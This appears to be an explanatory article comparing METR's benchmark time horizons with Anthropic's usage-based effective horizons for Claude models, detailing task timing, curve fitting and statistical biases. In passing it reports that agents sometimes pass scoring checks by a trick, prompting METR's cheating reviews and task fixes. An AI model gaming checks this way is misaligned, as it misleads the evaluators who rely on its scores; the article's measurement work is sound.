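# AI time-horizon benchmarks and the long tasks people complete with AI

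## Two ways to measure how long a task AI can handle

A time-horizon benchmark measures what an AI system can do by how long the same tasks take people. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Companies that run AI services can calculate a similar figure, the effective horizon, from their records of what people asked the systems to do and how it went. The effective horizon is the task length at which success in those records falls to one half.

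The 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was about 2 hours on a benchmark, 3.5 hours in records of requests sent by software (API records), and 19 hours in records of chats. The longest of these is more than nine times the shortest.

Anthropic presented the three numbers together in a summary of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The benchmark and real-use figures measure different things, so neither kind is simply the correct one. The benchmark figure measures what the model can complete by itself on a fixed list of tasks, while the real-use figures measure what people and the model complete together on tasks those people chose.

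### Agents and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a program called a scaffold gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. An agent can therefore try another fix when the first one fails, which a model that replies only once cannot do.

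A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so researchers can compare how different systems do on it. The usual result is a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. But success rates are an imperfect record of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than the last, and that nobody has a good way to convert a score on one benchmark into a score on another. If one model was scored on a 2019 test and another on a 2025 test, their percentages can't show how far apart the two models are.

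### Why human working time

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rated each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. They credit Richard Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI, and they cite similar ideas from Joseph Carlsmith and from Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR. Their new contribution was to measure this. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do them. One of the shortest, a question about which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. On this scale, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

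Human time is a better measure of a task's length than the agent's steps, the tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes, or the minutes on the clock, because it does not depend on how the agent goes about the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. Repeated failures can also stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a high count can reflect the agent's mistakes more than the demands of the job.

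Human time also predicts failure fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the longer people needed for a task, the less often models completed it, and that human time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in the models' success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of work, but also lists exceptions. AI systems fail at some spatial or simple physics puzzles that people solve in moments, and they quickly finish some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

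Even within software, the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People also differ in how long they take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between individuals would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A shift that large could account for the difference between 2 hours and 3.5 hours, but would fall far short of 19 hours.

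An agent's time horizon is different from its running time, which is how long the agent itself works. Readers often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent works for two hours, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its current measurements.

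### One bug fix, measured twice

Suppose a shop's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice. A competent programmer who is new to the code would need about four hours to find and fix the bug. Those four hours are the task's human-alone time, which is how long a competent person would need without AI.

Debugging appears in both measures. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. In the records of real use that Anthropic (2026) sampled in November 2025, fixing software errors was the most common task, making up 6% of chats and 10% of requests sent by software.

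To turn the double charge into a benchmark task, an evaluator writes the instructions in advance, puts a copy of the billing program on a test machine and writes the checks that a correct repair must pass. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agent will have. METR bases the human-alone time on how long they take. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead.

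Then the agent tries to fix the bug. It reads the instructions, searches the code, tries repairs, and stops when it submits its work or runs out of tokens or time. Nobody answers its questions or tells it that its first idea was wrong. One such run, from instructions to final answer without human help, is called a single attempt. A program runs the checks and records a success or a failure. METR makes six attempts per task, and people review any in which the agent appears to have passed the checks by a trick. METR then fits a curve to the results from more than a hundred tasks to estimate the time horizon.

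Suppose a programmer at the shop has the same bug on a list with several other jobs. The programmer picks the bug for Claude because Claude dealt with something similar last week. In the first message, the programmer includes the error log and says the trouble began after an update. Claude suggests a cause, but the programmer says they ruled it out yesterday. Claude looks elsewhere and proposes a repair, which the programmer tries. It almost works, and after one more message the double charges stop and the programmer closes the window.

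A turn is one message from the programmer and everything Claude does before it stops and waits for the next one. A session is the whole exchange, which in this case has three turns. Nobody timed a person doing the job alone and no program scored the outcome, so Anthropic has Claude read the transcript afterwards, estimate how long a competent professional would have needed without AI, and judge whether the task succeeded. Claude estimated that the average software request in chat would have taken a professional 3.3 hours, so the half-day bug fix is an ordinary case, and judged that 61% of these requests succeeded.

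The shop's billing system could also bypass the chat window and send every error report straight to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. Each API record that Anthropic analysed consists of one prompt and one response, because nothing links a request to earlier ones, even though some requests come from the middle of longer sessions. An API record therefore looks more like a benchmark attempt than a chat does, with less room for anyone to step in. The 3.5 hours from API records is also closer than the chat figure to the benchmark's 2 hours, but the missing back-and-forth may not be the whole reason, because API and chat users bring different work.

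The three figures imply different odds of fixing the four-hour bug. Four hours is well above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% point on the benchmark, so the model would be expected to fail more often than not. It is slightly above the 50% point in API records and far below it in chats, where tasks of that length mostly succeed.

### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Evaluators assign the tasks in a benchmark, but users choose their own. If the programmer at the shop had thought the double charge was too hard for Claude, there would have been no session and no failure for Anthropic to count. The benchmark includes the same bug however hard people expect it to be, and it counts every model's failure to fix it. Anthropic gives this as one of two reasons for the gap, since people bring tasks they are more confident will work. The other reason is that users can break a complex job into smaller steps, which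 gives Claude a chance to correct course.

People also turn to AI because they are stuck, so the tasks they choose may not always be easy. By Claude's estimate, users could have handled 82% of software requests without its help, compared with 96% of requests about everyday personal matters. The records do not include tasks that people did not bring to AI, so it is hard to tell how far this tendency offsets the preference for easy tasks.

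Users also get better at choosing tasks and explaining them. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that more experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. An effective horizon could therefore grow without any change in the model, because users had learned what to ask for and how. User skill doesn't affect a benchmark horizon, although the evaluators' choice of scaffold and tools does.

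### Who does the measuring

Most of the benchmark evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from those companies and has run joint risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR has no product whose sales depend on a long horizon, but its mission is to give early warning, so it is looking out for fast progress. It also needs the companies' goodwill for any access beyond what the public gets.

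Models have improved quickly since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months later. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that includes the 19-hour figure from the chats. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and models did worse on work that required judgment than on coding.

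The evidence from real use comes from the companies that hold the records. Anthropic sells access to Claude and recently listed its shares, so it gains when customers and investors believe that Claude can finish long jobs. It also controls what outsiders see. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. A company can also have reasons to prefer a low figure, because many developers have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of capability, and safeguards cost money.

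OpenAI and Google likewise sell the models they report on, and both have published figures on how AI performs in their own staff's work, but these figures imply shorter horizons than the benchmark does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate and found that the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, but they are large enough to count against any general rule that AI handles longer tasks in use than on tests.

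## How a benchmark turns results into a time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that relates how often the AI agent succeeded at each task to how long skilled people took on it.

### The tasks

The suite in the March 2025 paper had three parts. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks, each a single step of a developer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of difficult machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

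Some tasks have a right answer, so the scoring program records a pass or a fail. Others produce a number, such as how much faster a program runs after the agent rewrites it. METR sets the pass mark for these tasks at human level. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that the human participants also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours.

Work counts as a single task only if it can't easily be divided. A thousand one-hour maths problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR would treat them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

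### Timing people

For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. It uses only the successful attempts and combines their times with a geometric mean, which for three attempts is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. If three programmers fixed the shop's double charge in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean would be 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 4 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to the slowest person and suits a curve drawn on a scale of doublings, where 2 hours and 8 hours are equally far from 4. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer.

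People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which came from HCAST and RE-Bench. METR left out the failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Leaving them out can make a task look shorter than it is, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

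METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks in the original suite because nobody had finished them. METR introduced a larger suite in January 2026, and by Fithian's count, 29% of its tasks have no valid timings.

All these times are rough. In a March 2026 note on its statistical model, METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The people attempting the tasks were new to each task's code, so someone who works on it every day would be faster.

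### Running the agent and fitting the curve

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. Then it runs the agent on the main suite. The original paper used eight runs per task, but METR now uses six, which comes to about a thousand runs per model. The runs could finish in a day, but with restarts, repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating, the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

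METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, p depends on how many doublings separate t from h. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

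For example, a model might have a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the expression inside the exponential is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p is about 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so p is about 23%. Fixing the double charge, a four-hour task, is one doubling above the horizon, so the model has about a 35% chance of success.

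The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. For p to be 0.8, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3, and 2 hours halved 2.3 times is about 24 minutes. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold difference that Kwa and colleagues found. With a steeper slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 46 minutes, but the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours.

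METR chooses the h and b that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so four versions of one data-cleaning problem count as much as two unrelated tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons are both calculated from the same h and b, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Getting better at very hard tasks can make the curve shallower and so shorten a model's 80% horizon.

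The curve adds limited information beyond a model's overall success rate. If the tasks were spread evenly over the scale of doublings, METR could get nearly the same horizon by taking that rate and looking up the task length at the matching point in the list.

### From seconds to a working week

In the original paper, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR kept adding models to the chart during 2025 and revised the suite in January 2026.

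METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs and tasks that agents could pass by a trick. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its in-house testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table shows METR's 50% horizon estimates on both versions, as of January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

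| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 h 2 min (59 min to 4 h 12 min) | no new estimate |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

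Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks.

Models soon reached the limits of the new suite too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

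On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures apply to work with a checkable answer. A working week is about 40 hours, roughly twenty times the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out fourteen months before the update, though the two figures come from different suites.

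A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at the current pace AI would reach it in mid-2027.

### Why the intervals are so wide

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore mainly shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

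The time horizon depends strongly on which tasks are chosen, because about 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to 30 hours, and two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. In its March note, METR calls the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Running the same tasks more times would help little, since Fithian found that 83% of the time all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way.

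Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval includes the 3.5 hours from Anthropic's API records but not the 19 hours from chats, so the choice of tasks alone could explain the smaller gap. METR also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks with the new testing software and got 2 hours 44 minutes, about a third more than before, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

The intervals get wider near the top of the suite. To find the point where success falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it passes, and the strongest models fail very few. On the original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate, because there were too few long tasks to rule out a much higher value. Doubling the number of long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. Before that revision, METR's note on the method's limits had reported having no idea whether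 the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its suite had few tasks longer than that, and the longest took about 30 hours, less than twice as long. For horizons near 16 hours, there was therefore little data on how steeply success falls beyond the horizon, and the result depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The lengths of the longest tasks were also mostly estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. If four people attempt a 20-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 80 hours of skilled work, and the failed attempts produce no usable timing. According to the same author, building tasks and timing people were so expensive that the team did only enough to establish the trend.

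### What changes when the model changes

The March note followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. The procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

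The logistic curve causes a similar distortion. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be easy. A steep curve would make those failures extremely improbable, so the best fit is a shallower curve. Because there are few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

METR showed this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

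METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

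Fithian also found that the shared slope worked better. Letting the curve bend where extra human time adds little difficulty improved the predictions further. This mattered most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals.

Errors in the human times probably make the longest horizons too long as well. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite because someone overestimated their times, and a model that passes one of these gets credit for more work than it did. When METR capped all tasks at 8 hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added artificial errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%, but METR says the correct reduction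 for a leading model could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

These corrections all shorten the longest horizons, while including failed human attempts lengthens them. Most of the alternative estimates still fall within the published intervals, but this reflects the width of the intervals as much as the quality of the model.

### The few tasks in the middle

In late 2025 a critic objected that METR's results for that year depended on very few tasks. The best models then had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the original suite were in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, and many of the tasks were security contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could train a model on similar problems and raise its horizon, perhaps without intending to.

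A few tasks can matter a lot to a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, and its published horizon at the time was 59 minutes.

METR's March note tests part of this objection. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are fully public, including their solutions, so METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

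The drop came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR concluded that the high scores were probably genuine and that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

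Removing the public tasks is a better check for leaked solutions than for training on similar problems. A developer who knows that a suite contains security contests can train a model on other security contests, and this check would not reveal it.

The critic also questioned how well the time people take on a task predicts AI success without the very short tasks. Another reader refitted the data without them and found that the success rate still fell by 7 to 8 percentage points with each doubling of task length. But human time then explained only about half of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%, so much of the close fit in the original paper came from including tasks that last a few seconds.

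### How firm the trend is

Defenders of the chart replied that the case for exponential growth never depended on those 14 tasks, because the trend covers six years and also appears on other benchmarks. Going from GPT-2's 2-second horizon to a working week takes about 16 doublings, so getting any one model's horizon wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the slope. Many errors also affect all the models together. If the suite's four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model that attempts them gets too long a horizon, and the ratio between two models' horizons changes less than either horizon does. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

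The trend is more vulnerable to errors that vary with task length. For example, when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, they got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The human times for that benchmark were estimates, and they were too low, particularly for the easiest tasks. This shortened the weaker models' horizons and made progress look faster.

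The same problem could affect METR's own long tasks, most of which have only estimated times. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

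Fithian's analysis also suggests that METR's chart may be better for tracking progress than for stating it in hours. The statistical model behind the chart first gives each AI an ability score, then converts that score into human time. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published trend almost exactly, and more closely than Fithian's own corrected horizons did. The conversion into hours depends on how difficulty rises with human time. That pattern was found on tasks of up to 30 hours, which is less than a working week, and Fithian sees no reason to assume it will continue on longer tasks.

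## How completion of long tasks is measured in real use

The effective horizons of 3.5 hours and 19 hours come from Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report. It used a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million records from its API, all from 13 to 20 November 2025. The chats came from free and paid accounts and mostly represent consumers, while the API records mostly represent businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most but not all of this work, so the two figures reflect a mix of models, while METR's 2-hour figure is for a single model.

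### How Claude labels the records

To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers don't read the sampled conversations. Claude acts as a transcript classifier, reading each one and answering a fixed set of questions. The effective horizon uses two of the answers, how long the task would take a person working alone and whether it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers the questions, so in most cases the same model did the work and judged the result.

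Anthropic tested the questions on a small set of chats in which users had sent feedback, which gives its staff permission to read them. A researcher rated the same chats, and Anthropic revised or dropped questions on which Claude's answers didn't match the researcher's well. Claude's answers about success matched the researcher's better when the question was simple than when it was detailed. Its time estimates were much better when it reasoned in writing first. Anthropic tested the API versions of the questions on internal and artificial records.

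Anthropic describes the resulting labels as directionally accurate. If Claude rates one kind of task as longer than another, it probably is longer, but the number of hours may be wrong. The labels can therefore be used to show that success falls as tasks get longer, but not to determine the length at which success reaches 50%, because that depends on the actual hours and percentages.

| | Claude.ai chats | API records |
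|---|---|---|
| Average human-alone time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time for a person working with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share that Claude judged successful | 67% | 49% |
| Share related to work | 46% | 74% |
| Length at which the fitted line reaches 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Chat users brought longer tasks than API customers did, but their tasks succeeded more often. Within chats, longer tasks succeeded less often. Requests about everyday personal matters averaged 1.8 hours and succeeded 78% of the time, while software requests, which were longer, succeeded 61% of the time.

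### From two million records to two lines

Anthropic first sorts conversations by O*NET task, rather than comparing individual conversations by length. O*NET is a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and Claude matches every record to an entry. More than 3,000 entries appeared in the chats.

Fixing the shop's double charge would go under the entry for modifying software to correct errors, which covers about 60,000 of the chats and 100,000 of the API records. Anthropic averages the estimated lengths and success rates of all the records in an entry, so those 60,000 chats become a single point on the chart. A four-hour bug fix is averaged with every other bug fix, from correcting a small error in one function to reworking a whole codebase, so it doesn't appear on the chart as a four-hour task.

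Anthropic leaves out entries with fewer than 100 records, because averages based on few records are unreliable. It sorts the rest by average length, divides them into 20 groups of equal size and plots the average length and success of each group. Then it fits a straight line for each service.

In the API data, success falls from around 60% for entries that average less than an hour to roughly 45% for those that average more than five, a drop of about 3 percentage points per hour. The trend line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. Success in chats falls much more slowly, and the trend line doesn't reach 50% within the data. Anthropic extrapolated that line and found that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

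METR's curve plots each task at its own length, but averaging tasks by O*NET entry can make long tasks look easier than they are. Suppose an entry contains nine one-hour jobs, seven of which succeed, and one 40-hour job, which fails. The average length is 4.9 hours and the success rate is 70%. On the chart, this looks like evidence that Claude can usually do five-hour tasks, although every successful job took one hour. Entries like this make the line shallower and move its 50% point to a longer task length. How much this affects Anthropic's figures depends on how widely task lengths vary within each entry.

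### Unfinished jobs in the API sample

An API record holds only one prompt and one response. An agent sends the model a new request on each pass through its loop, so a single job is spread over many records.

If the shop's agent needed twelve requests to fix the double charge, Anthropic's sample might include only the fourth, in which Claude asks to open a log file. A classifier reading only this exchange would see instructions to repair a billing program but no repair. It could reasonably record a failed four-hour task, even though the agent fixed the bug eight requests later. It could also treat opening the log file as the whole task and record a success on something that would take a person a minute. Neither record would be good evidence of whether Claude can complete a four-hour job.

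A chat record contains the whole conversation, so the classifier can usually determine how the work ended. What the records include may therefore explain part of the gap between 49% and 67%, in addition to chat users' chances to correct Claude during the work.

### Why API success averages only 49%

The line for API records doesn't match their averages. It falls by about 3 percentage points per hour and reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours, so success should be about 55% at 1.7 hours, the average for API records. Their actual success rate is 49%.

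The two figures probably differ because they weight the records differently. A line fitted by least squares, the standard method, passes through the average of its points, which here come from O*NET entries. Anthropic mentions weighting by number of records under another chart in the report but not under this one, so an entry with 100 API records probably counts as much as the bug-fixing entry with 100,000. The 49% is an average over records, so common kinds of work have much more influence on it. The ten most common entries make up 32% of API records.

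This difference in weighting only matters if common tasks succeed more or less often than rarer tasks of the same length. Suppose ten kinds of work each take 1.5 hours. One kind has 900 records and succeeds 45% of the time. The other nine have 100 records each and succeed 60% of the time. The average over kinds of work is 58.5%, but the average over records is 52.5%. This 6-point difference is about the same as the one in the API data.

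Software is probably the main reason that common API tasks have lower success rates. In chats, software requests were only slightly longer than average, but their success rate was 6 percentage points lower. About half of API records involve computing or mathematical work, compared with about a third of chats. Records from the middle of a session could also lower the API success rate, because a coding agent that sends dozens of requests for one job creates dozens of records of unfinished work.

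The rare entries that Anthropic left out of the chart are unlikely to explain the difference. Even if they made up 12% of API records, nearly all of those records would have to be failures to lower the average from 55% to 49%.

If every record counted equally, the API horizon would be much shorter. The line would pass close to the average of the records, 1.7 hours and 49% success, so any downward slope would put the 50% crossing at a shorter length. If success fell by 3 percentage points per hour, the crossing would be at about 1.4 hours, below METR's 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finding that API use has a longer horizon than the benchmark therefore depends on giving rare kinds of work as much weight as common ones.

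A company that wants to know how often its two-hour requests will succeed should count every record. For a comparison with METR, giving each kind of work equal weight is closer to METR's own method, which also gives less weight to similar tasks but doesn't go as far as counting 100,000 bug fixes as one entry.

### Extending the chat line to 19 hours

The chat figure is much more sensitive to small errors than the API figure because the chat line is shallower. If the line passes near the average chat, at 3.1 hours and 67%, it has to fall 17 points over the next 16 hours, or about 1.1 points per hour, to reach 50% at 19 hours. If the true slope were steeper by a quarter of a point per hour, the line would cross 50% at 16 hours, and if it were shallower by the same amount, at 24 hours.

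The horizons are also sensitive to small errors in judging success. If Claude overestimates success rates by 5 percentage points at every task length, the true chat horizon is about 14 hours rather than 19, and the true API horizon is 1.8 hours rather than 3.5.

The shape of the line matters even more. On Anthropic's straight line, success falls by the same number of points with every extra hour, so it drops as much from 1 hour to 2 as from 18 to 19. METR's curve depends on doublings of task length instead. If chat success fell by a fixed amount per doubling, on a line with the same height and slope as Anthropic's at 3.1 hours, it would fall only 2.3 points per doubling and wouldn't reach 50% until tasks took more than 500 hours.

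In the chat data, success falls too slowly with task length, and the data end too early, to show where it would reach 50%. They therefore don't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do three months' work in a chat. Assuming a fixed loss of success per doubling of task length changes the API estimate less, because the API line reaches 50% within the data. That assumption gives an API horizon of about 2.5 hours if entries under one hour are counted as half an hour and those over five hours as five and a half.

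Chat success also changes little with the level of education a task requires. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of college-level tasks. The small difference is consistent with a shallow line, but Claude made these estimates as well, so it could also mean that Claude's ratings don't separate easy tasks from hard ones very well.

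### How noisy time estimates lengthen the horizon

Errors in the estimated lengths can make the line relating success to task length too shallow, even when the estimates are right on average. If Claude labels some one-hour tasks as six hours and some six-hour tasks as one hour, each group will contain a mix of short tasks and long ones. Because short tasks succeed more often, the difference in success between the two groups will then be smaller than the real difference between short and long tasks, an effect called attenuation bias.

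The size of the effect depends on r, the share of the variation in estimated length that is real. If the estimates are perfect, r is 1. If random errors cause half the variation, r is 0.5, and the fitted line falls only half as fast as it should. The line still passes through the average length and the average success rate, so it reaches 50% at:

crossing = mean length + (mean success − 0.5) / (r × slope)

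Here the slope is the true fall in success per hour, written as a positive number. Suppose the average task takes 3 hours, 67% of tasks succeed, and success falls by 2 percentage points per hour. With perfect estimates, the crossing is 3 + 0.17 / 0.02 = 11.5 hours. With r = 0.5, the measured slope is half the true one, so the crossing is 3 + 0.17 / 0.01 = 20 hours. Noise in the estimates alone adds 8.5 hours to the horizon.

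The same formula can remove the noise from a measured crossing. The true crossing is r times as far from the average length as the measured crossing is. The table applies this to Anthropic's two figures, using the average length of 3.1 hours for chats and a made-up average of 2 hours per O*NET entry for the API. The made-up value affects only how quickly the figures fall.

| Share of variation that is real (r) | Chat horizon without noise | API horizon without noise |
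|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 0.75 | 15 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 0.5 | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 0.25 | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |

Noise affects the chat figure much more because 50% is so far from the average chat's success rate. But noise can't explain the whole difference between chats and the benchmark. If the average chat takes 3.1 hours and succeeds 67% of the time, a line showing success falling with task length must cross 50% above 3.1 hours, which is longer than METR's 2 hours.

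Noise can also shorten an estimated horizon. If every API record counted equally, average success would be 49%. Because that is below 50%, a line made shallower by noise would cross 50% at a shorter task length than the true line would.

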